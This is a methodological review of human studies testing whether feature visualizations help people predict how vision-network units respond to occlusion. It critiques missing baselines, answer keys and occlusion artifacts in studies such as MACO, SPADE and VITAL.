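Suppose a photograph shows a hot dog next to broccoli, and the unit is the score for "broccoli". One square covers the broccoli and the other covers the hot dog. To answer correctly, a participant only needs to recognise that the synthetic images show broccoli. Someone who saw the word "broccoli" instead would probably do at least as well. Trials like this test whether people can tell which class a visualization represents.

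When both squares are on the same object, participants need to know more than the object's class. If one square covers a peacock's head and the other its tail, the word "peacock" wouldn't help them choose, but a visualization full of tail feathers could. Fel and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two kinds of trial, so MACO's advantage could come mostly from making classes easier to recognise.

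The experiment also had no group that saw natural exemplars, so it doesn't test whether MACO has an advantage over them. For a class score, these would mostly be photographs of the class, which are very easy to recognise and might work as well as MACO or better.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They cite the earlier evidence that photographs are more useful, and they recommend using visualizations alongside other methods. They also note that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an image that shows it may need wave strengths unlike those of real photographs, which MACO does not allow.

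It is also unclear how far the result extends to other classes. The analysis allowed for some of the 19 classes being easier than others but assumed that each visualization method helped equally with all of them. If MACO helped a lot with a few classes and little with the rest, another 19 classes could give a noticeably different result.

### Tailoring the visualization to one photograph

A single synthetic image can mislead people when a unit responds to several unrelated things. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) try to solve this by making a separate visualization for each photograph. They remove the network connections that matter least for processing that photograph, then apply an existing visualization method to what remains.

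For example, ResNet50 misclassified a photograph of a matchstick as a lighter. The ordinary visualization of the "lighter" score did not help explain the error, but the tailored one showed a match head.

In their human study, the researchers used 100 photographs that ResNet50 had misclassified. In each photograph, they identified one region for the correct class and one for the class the network chose, using Score-CAM, an algorithm that estimates how much each region contributes to a class score. They kept only photographs in which the two regions did not overlap.

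The participant saw the photograph, a visualization for one of the two classes, and two cropped copies of the photograph, each showing one of the regions. They could choose the region that activated the unit or decline to choose. The researchers did not tell them the class name. Twenty-four volunteers completed 746 trials, some with visualizations made by the 2017 method and some with the tailored version.

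| | 2017 method | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the region picked by Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Chose the other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Declined to choose | 22.9% | 12.6% |
| Estimated accuracy if forced to choose | 68% | 76% |

The last row is an estimate that counts half of the undecided trials as correct, to make the scores more comparable with those of other studies. This reduces SPADE's advantage from 13 points to 8. Roughly half of the original 13 points arose because people who saw the tailored images were more willing to choose. When people did choose, they agreed with Score-CAM 79.9% of the time with SPADE and 73.6% without it. If the 746 trials were split about evenly, this gap could be due to chance.

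The study had no group without visualizations, but the researchers chose at random which of the two classes to visualize, so either region was equally likely to be correct. Anyone who ignored the visualization would therefore score 50% on average, however good their common sense. This solves the problem that Fel and colleagues had in their pilot.

It also means the 2017 method did fairly well here, with an estimated 68% against a baseline of 50%. This is further reason to doubt that the method is useless for class scores in ResNet50. People seem able to use its images when choosing between two separate regions that favour different classes.

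But Soltani Moakhar and colleagues scored answers by whether they agreed with the estimates of an algorithm, Score-CAM, not by measured changes in activation. If Score-CAM randomly picked the wrong region in 10% of trials, a participant who was right in 80% of trials would agree with it in only 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Such random errors would shrink SPADE's advantage and could not create it, but errors that Score-CAM and SPADE share could create one.

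The task is also partly a matching task, as the instructions demonstrated it by pointing out which crop looked more like the visualization. The method starts from the same photograph the participant is judging, so the visualization may contain details of it. The references in the 2021 study came from elsewhere, so participants had to apply what they had learned to a new image. A good score with SPADE shows that people can read an explanation of one photograph, which is useful for investigating a mistake, but not that they could predict the unit's behaviour on a different photograph.

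### Building the visualization from photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) relies on real images even more heavily. Its method adjusts an image until the activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those produced by a set of real images, rather than maximising the activation. For a channel inside the network, the set consists of 50 image patches that strongly activate the channel, and an algorithm gives more weight to the activations that seem relevant to it.

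In one of their human studies, 42 participants answered questions about four class scores and nine inner channels of ResNet50. The comparison included DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics but works only for class scores.

| Visualization | Class scores | Inner channels |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
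| 2017 method | 90.48% | 87.30% |

It is unclear how closely this study resembles the earlier ones. Görgün and colleagues say they followed the protocol of the 2021 and MACO studies. Participants read on the welcome page that the study examined whether visualizations help people predict the effects of changes "like occlusions". The researchers also compare the study to another of their tasks, in which people rated how well a visualization matched a set of photographs. They do not say where any squares were placed, and they do not report a group that saw only photographs or a group that saw no explanation.

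The missing baseline is a serious problem because the scores are so high. People scored 87% on inner channels with the 2017 method, compared with 67% in 2021. Görgün and colleagues used MACO's settings for shifting and cropping the image, but this change to the method is unlikely to explain 20 points. The questions were probably much easier. If people would have scored 83% without any explanation, as in the MACO pilot, the 2017 method added about 4 points and VITAL about 12. If they would have scored 50%, the gains were 37 and 45 points.

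High scores also make it hard to tell methods apart. For class scores, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%, so the experiment can't show which is better. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class scores and 126 for inner channels. If those counts are right, people made 6 mistakes on inner channels with VITAL, 14 with MACO and 16 with the 2017 method. The difference between VITAL and MACO is about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. VITAL may well be better, but the study is too small to establish this.

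A comparison with photographs would be particularly informative because the method starts from images that strongly activate the unit, so its output is in effect a summary of them. Görgün and colleagues measured how much the result depends on these images by adding 20 photographs of other classes to the set. CLIP, a separate model, then recognised the right class in 47% of the visualizations, down from 67%, while ResNet50 still assigned more than 99% of them to the right class. The choice of photographs can therefore change how recognisable a visualization is to another model while barely affecting the response of the network under study.

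This weakens the original argument that visualizations show what causes a unit to activate, because that argument assumed the optimiser adds only what raises the activation. An optimiser that imitates photographs may also add whatever usually accompanies the cause. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of grass, which may appear in many photographs that activate a unit for bird beaks. Their relevance algorithm is meant to filter out the grass, so whether the image shows causes depends largely on how well that algorithm works.

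### Asking people where a feature appears

Colin and colleagues abandoned the two-option format in 2026, after showing that people can succeed at the matching task by elimination. In one part of their new study, participants saw an explanation of a feature and clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other part, they described the feature in words. The researchers analysed data from 377 people across both parts.

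Colin and colleagues took their features from a sparse autoencoder instead of using single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each dictionary had 3,840 or 7,680 patterns, and only 38 could be active for any one patch of an image. Each pattern is meant to stand for one thing, whereas a single channel may respond to several.

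To score a click, the researchers located the feature with an algorithm called RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph many times and records how strongly the feature responds. A pixel gets a high value if the feature tends to respond strongly when that pixel is visible. Participants predict only a location, but their clicks are scored using interventions much like those in the occlusion-prediction task.

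A click's score depends on how the value at that pixel ranks among all the pixels in the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

Suppose 70% of pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel that ranks above 91% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click that ranks above only 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

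A random click does not actually average 0.5, however. It is equally likely to have any rank, so its expected score is

0.25 · p_μ + 0.75 · (1 − p_μ) = 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ

A random click scores 0.5 on average only if half of the pixels are below the mean. When a feature appears in one small area, more than half are below it, and if 70% are (p_μ = 0.7), a random click scores 0.40 on average. The chance level therefore still varies between features, which the formula was meant to prevent. This variation doesn't explain the ranking of the networks, because those with more concentrated features scored higher even though random clicks score lower on such features.

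The table gives each network's median score out of 100. The last column shows the same clicks scored with a second algorithm, HSIC, which also works by altering parts of the photograph.

| Network | Training | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 74 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80 | 69 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 80 | 72 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 80 | 72 |
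| SigLIP | Images with text | 71 | 58 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71 | 65 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose networks in the last four rows are less interpretable than a network of the same size trained on labelled photographs. However, the choice of answer key evidently affects the results. ViT-B comes first with either key, but with HSIC its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from about 6 points to 1, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.71, which is not significant with only six networks.

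The study also lacked a control group that clicked without seeing an explanation. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to each network's classification. If participants clicked on these same photographs, as the number of trials suggests, the features would often have been on the main object. Participants could then have scored well by clicking on that object, although the instructions warned them that the feature might be elsewhere. The 83% in the MACO pilot shows how well such a strategy can work.

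The study provides even less evidence about feature visualizations themselves. Each explanation combined a synthetic MACO image with nine natural exemplars and nine heatmaps showing where the feature appeared in them, so participants could have ignored the synthetic image. Removing it for a random half of the participants would have shown what it contributed.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet this network had the lowest click score under RISE, and people's written descriptions of its features agreed with each other less than for any other network. People may likewise find newer visualizations more convincing without being able to predict more from them.

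### What changed between the studies

The later studies used different units, different ways of choosing the correct answer and different comparison groups, often all at once.

| Study | Units | Participant's task | Source of the correct answer | Group with no explanation | Group with only natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 study | 18 inner channels | Choose between two covered copies | Measured activation | Yes | Yes |
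| Fel and colleagues | 19 class scores | Choose between two covered copies | Measured activation | Yes | No |
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | Class scores | Choose between two revealed regions | Score-CAM | No, but 50% by design | No |
| Görgün and colleagues | 4 class scores, 9 inner channels | Choose between options | Not described | None reported | None reported |
| Colin and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder features | Click on a location | RISE | No | No |

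The move from inner channels to class scores matters most for the original question because the output layer already has labels, so an explanation that reveals only the class adds little. Among the newer methods, MACO has the best evidence of helping people predict the effects of occlusion, but that evidence covers only class scores. The VITAL study included inner channels but had no baseline.

No later study compared a newer visualization with natural exemplars alone. The MACO experiment could have included this comparison by adding one group, at a cost of little more than $60 in payments, since each group had about 44 people after exclusions and each participant earned $1.40. If the standard error had been similar to those of the other comparisons, the experiment could easily have detected a gap between MACO and natural exemplars as large as the one between MACO and the 2017 method.

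## Is occluding a patch a fair test of causal understanding?

The occlusion-prediction task relies on the assumption that covering part of a photograph with a flat square removes what was there and changes nothing else. This is only approximately true. When the approximation is poor, someone who understands a unit perfectly may still choose the wrong occluded copy, and low accuracy would then result from a flaw in the test rather than in the visualizations.

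### Imprecise squares

Zimmermann and colleagues concede that using the same size of square for every unit limits how precisely the square can cover the part of a photograph that drives the unit. The answer key is still correct, because the researchers measured the unit's activation for both copies. But a square makes the task easier if it also hides neighbouring features, and harder if it hides only part of a large one.

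A more precise method would hide the feature itself instead of a fixed area. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, do this for features that people can name, such as a smile. They use SigLIP, a model that relates images to text, to score how well each small patch of an image matches the name. They then hide every patch that scores above

τ = μ + 1.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that image. This hides about 7% of the patches, less than half the area of the 2021 square. But somebody has to name the feature first, and for most inner units nobody knows what to name.

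### Does the square itself affect the unit?

A convolutional network can't leave out part of its input, so it processes the occluding square like the rest of the image. That includes the square's four sharp edges, which were not in the photograph.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion *missingness bias*. They blacked out more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once the patches covered a quarter of the image, most predictions had little to do with what was still visible. The results were similar for InceptionV3, a later relative of the network in the 2021 study, and for patches filled with the dataset's average colour instead of black.

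The 2021 study altered its photographs much less, covering only 16% of each image with a single square. Scattered black patches look a bit like a crossword puzzle, unlike a single dull square. Jain and colleagues also found less bias with very large patches than with small ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most probable labels before and after covering part of each image, and found that they agreed for 97.8% of the images. This check may be lenient, because they do not specify how many of the five labels had to match.

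Even a strict version of the check would reveal little about one inner unit. The output combines the effects of thousands of channels, so a single channel can change drastically without altering the most probable labels. The researchers chose one of the two squares because it lowered the unit's activation as far as possible, and nearly all the covered images still passed. The check therefore can't show whether the edges of a square have shifted that activation by a smaller amount.

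The output can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. A simple linear correction to the class scores removed much of this bias across the paper's medical datasets, and the paper concludes that the bias is often superficial. If so, a changed label doesn't necessarily mean that the square has badly disrupted the inner layers. However, the study did not measure individual inner units.

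Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *What is Missing?*. For each channel in a late layer, they pasted a random 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated it most. Average activation fell by roughly a tenth, from 2.98 to 2.68 in VGG19 and from 0.18 to 0.16 in ResNet-50. Hiding the corner presumably caused part of that fall, so the side effects of an artificial patch seem modest in late layers. They are more of a worry in early layers, because many units there respond to edges and the 2021 square adds as much as 360 pixels of edge.

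Both copies contain a square, so any side effect they share cancels out in the comparison. But the squares differ in colour and surroundings, and the researchers searched thousands of positions for the highest activation. If the square hides nothing that matters to the unit at a hundred positions on a lawn, the search will pick the one where the square itself activates the unit most. This doesn't matter when the other square lowers the activation from 10 to 4. When the copies are nearly tied, the right answer may depend on how the unit reacts to a dull square, which participants could not learn from any reference image.

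### What should fill the square?

Filling a square with the average colour of the pixels it hides removes shapes and textures but keeps the overall colour. If a lawn activates a unit that responds to green, covering the lawn with such a square may hardly change the activation, because the square is also green.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) documents this kind of failure in LIME, a method that estimates how important each region of an image is by covering different combinations of regions. LIME works poorly when the fill resembles the region it replaces. For one photograph of a band-aid, the researchers tried eight flat-colour fills, and LIME never identified the band-aid as the most important region, but it did when they replaced regions with photorealistic content. Jain and colleagues earlier ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours and found that the explanations agreed with one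 another barely more than random ones would.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They tested more than 15 methods for finding the important pixels in an image by replacing the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how quickly ResNet-50's class score fell. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

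They also proved that this happens in linear models, where nothing complicated is going on. Take a unit with the activation

a = x₁ + 3x₂

and an image with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2, which gives 14. Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the activation by 8, and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 6, so x₁ seems more important. Now add random noise averaging 0.5 to each input instead. The activation changes by 0.5 on average for x₁ and by 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ seems more important. Neither result is a mistake. They describe the effects of different interventions.

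None of the common fills that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept the image close to what the network normally processes. One of their results is more encouraging for the 2021 study. As they replaced more of an image, 80% of the score they measured accumulated in the early steps, while the images were still fairly close to the network's normal inputs. Covering a small part of a photograph may therefore do limited harm, although they replaced the highest-ranked pixels rather than one large square.

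*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which studied medical images, also found that results varied with the replacement value and that there was no clear criterion for choosing one. But a change in ranking can be less meaningful than it looks. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching from blur to average colour reordered the methods, but they were barely distinguishable in the experiment with either fill.

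Researchers could easily test how much the fill matters in the 2021 study without recruiting new participants. They could keep the 180 photographs and the positions of the squares, fill the squares with black, blur or realistic content, and count how often the other copy becomes the right answer. If the right answer almost never changed, the objection would be much weaker. Otherwise, they could repeat the analysis without the affected trials.

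Researchers using a vision transformer can leave out patches of an image instead of filling them in. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced missingness bias. Researchers can't do this with a convolutional network such as InceptionV1. Retraining such a network on partly covered images also reduced the bias, but people would then be predicting the behaviour of a different network.

### When covering a cause changes nothing

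Suppose a photograph shows two equally prominent dog heads, and the unit's activation equals its stronger response to either head:

a = max(10, 10) = 10

Covering one head leaves the other visible, so the unit's activation stays at 10. Occlusion therefore makes it seem that neither head matters, although either one alone is enough to activate the unit fully.

By contrast, if a unit adds its responses to the two heads, covering one removes exactly what that head contributed. For example, if the heads contribute 6 and 4, covering the first lowers the activation by 6. The table also includes a unit that activates only when both heads are visible.

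| How the unit combines the heads | Both visible | Left head covered | Right head covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the stronger response | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Adds contributions of 6 and 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Needs both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion measures the effect of a region p as

φ(p) = a(x) − a(O(x, p))

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that covering a region measures its contribution only when everything else is present. The Shapley value, a standard remedy, averages the region's contribution over every combination of the other regions being present or absent. For the unit that takes the stronger response, covering the left head lowers the activation by 0 if the right head is visible and by 10 if it isn't, so the left head's Shapley value is 5. It is also 5 for the unit that needs both heads, where the two drops are reversed. Since the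 averages are identical, we need the whole row of the table to tell the units apart.

A participant who has correctly worked out that a unit responds to dog heads will expect covering one of two heads in an image to lower the activation. If the unit takes the stronger of the two responses, that prediction is wrong, and the right answer depends on a trivial difference between the heads. Such trials are at least easy to detect and leave out, because their relative activation difference is close to zero.

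The example is also less damaging to the 2021 study than it first appears. In that study, a unit's activation is averaged over all image positions, so heads in different places would each add to it. Redundancy is more likely between features that are close together. For instance, the pooling branch keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so covering one of two neighbouring features may not change that branch's output.

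### When covering something raises the activation

Some units respond partly to what is missing from an image. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of something if adding that thing lowers the unit's activation. This can happen when a channel that detects the thing has a negative connection to the unit, and something else activates the unit when the thing is absent.

They found a ResNet-50 channel that seems to combine the presence of Border Collie features with the absence of features of another breed, the Leonberger. With invented numbers, such a unit might have the activation

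a = 10 · (Border Collie visible) − 6 · (Leonberger visible)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. A photograph of both dogs gives 4. Covering the Leonberger raises the activation to 10.

A maximising image may not reveal this, because including the Leonberger would lower the activation that the optimiser maximises. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained on images of scattered red, blue and purple pixels. Half of the images also contained one green pixel, and one output learned to respond when there was no green. The patches that activated this output most had no green pixels, so nothing in them suggested that green mattered. The green pixel appeared in the patches that activated the output least.

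The natural photographs that activate a unit most also tend to lack whatever suppresses it, so this problem doesn't explain why feature visualizations were no more helpful than photographs. But both might work better alongside weakly activating images, which the 2021 occlusion study did not include.

To see how common suppression is, Hesse and colleagues searched ImageNet photographs for the patches that activated each late-layer channel least, and pasted them into the photographs that activated it most:

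| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| With a suppressing patch | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The suppressing patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 VGG19 channels and in 2,036 of 2,048 ResNet-50 channels. The effect was weaker in ResNet-50's middle layers. In one of them, the average was 0.45 with random patches and 0.38 with suppressing ones.

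These results show that almost any late channel can be suppressed, but the patches were the most suppressing ones in a large collection. Ordinary photographs may rarely contain anything that suppresses a unit as much. The photographs in the 2021 study are even less likely to, because they were among those that activated their units most strongly. Comparing each uncovered photograph with whichever of its covered copies activated the unit more would show how often covering part of a photograph substantially raised the activation.

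Occlusion is a poor way to test whether people understand what suppresses a unit, because it can only hide what a photograph already contains. In a better test, people would predict which of two patches lowers the unit's activation more when pasted into the photograph.

### Beyond the most activating photographs

The 2021 study used only photographs that activate a unit very strongly, so it provides little evidence about moderate activations, which matter for understanding what a unit does on ordinary images.

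Ordinary photographs would not always be harder to judge. A brick wall may activate a brick-detecting unit more than a house with one brick chimney does, but a square can hide the whole chimney and only a little of the wall, which would make the house easier to judge.

For units that respond to several unrelated things, moderately activating photographs probably make the task harder. Such a photograph may contain something that never appears in the strongest exemplars or the visualizations, so the references would not help. The only evidence on less extreme photographs comes from the matching task, where accuracy fell sharply.

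A study of moderate activations would also need a different measure of how far apart the two copies' activations are. Suppose a photograph gives an activation of 0.5 and its two copies give 0.6 and 0.2. The relative activation difference is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.8, which looks large only because the unit barely responds to the photograph. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the unit's activations across the whole dataset would avoid this.

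### What does a wrong prediction show?

Suppose a participant chooses the wrong copy in a trial where none of these objections applies: the right answer is the same with every fill, and the activations are far apart. The visualization may be misleading, or the participant may have misread a good one. The unit may also have no simple description, in which case no image could have helped much.

People who saw feature visualizations agreed with each other only slightly, which is some evidence that the images didn't clearly mislead everyone in the same way. But people would also disagree if the images were accurate and hard to read, or if the unit responded to a mix of unrelated features.

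Researchers could learn more by asking participants to describe what they think the unit responds to. They could then hide that feature with a method like the one Tokas and colleagues developed, but record the unit's activation instead of a class probability.

| Result of hiding what the participant described | Most likely explanation of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| The activation falls sharply | The participant had the right idea but misapplied it to the photograph |
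| Little changes, but other people's descriptions work | The participant misread a good visualization |
| Little changes, and most people gave the same description | The visualization is misleading |
| Little changes, and nobody's description works | The visualization is unreadable, or the unit has no simple description |

The method would need a control for the effect of hiding any part of the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable one. The researchers blur the region where an inner feature responds, record that feature's activation, and compare it with the activation after blurring random regions of the same image. SigLIP may also identify the wrong region. Tokas and colleagues warn that such models can confuse related ideas, such as "baldness" and "male".

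Inpainting could make the altered photographs look more natural. A generative model removes an object and fills the gap with plausible background, so the unit has no square to react to. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace 10% to 50% of an image. When more than 50% is replaced, the generator often just adds another object.

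Even a small edit can fail to remove the feature it targets. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If researchers cut out the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, because snow fits the rest of the photograph. The activation hardly changes, so snow appears not to matter. Researchers would have to check that each edit removed the feature.

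Graded occlusion would help when a photograph contains the feature more than once. Researchers could cover one dog head, then the other, then both, and ask participants to predict which step lowers the activation most. Someone who knows only that the unit responds to dog heads could not tell whether it adds its responses to the two heads or takes the stronger one. If people predicted well with one head in the photograph and badly with two, they would have learned the feature from the visualization but not how the unit combines several instances of it.

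Letting participants choose their own edits might be the most informative design. Zimmermann and colleagues gave people only two options so that they could run the experiment on a large scale. Participants could instead erase or paste in part of a photograph, see the new activation, and try again, aiming to halve the activation in as few edits as possible. Someone who had misread a good visualization should recover after a few attempts. People with a misleading visualization should start out worse than people with no references. If the unit had no simple description, neither group should improve much on new photographs. The edits would need a size limit, because anyone can lower the activation by erasing the whole picture.
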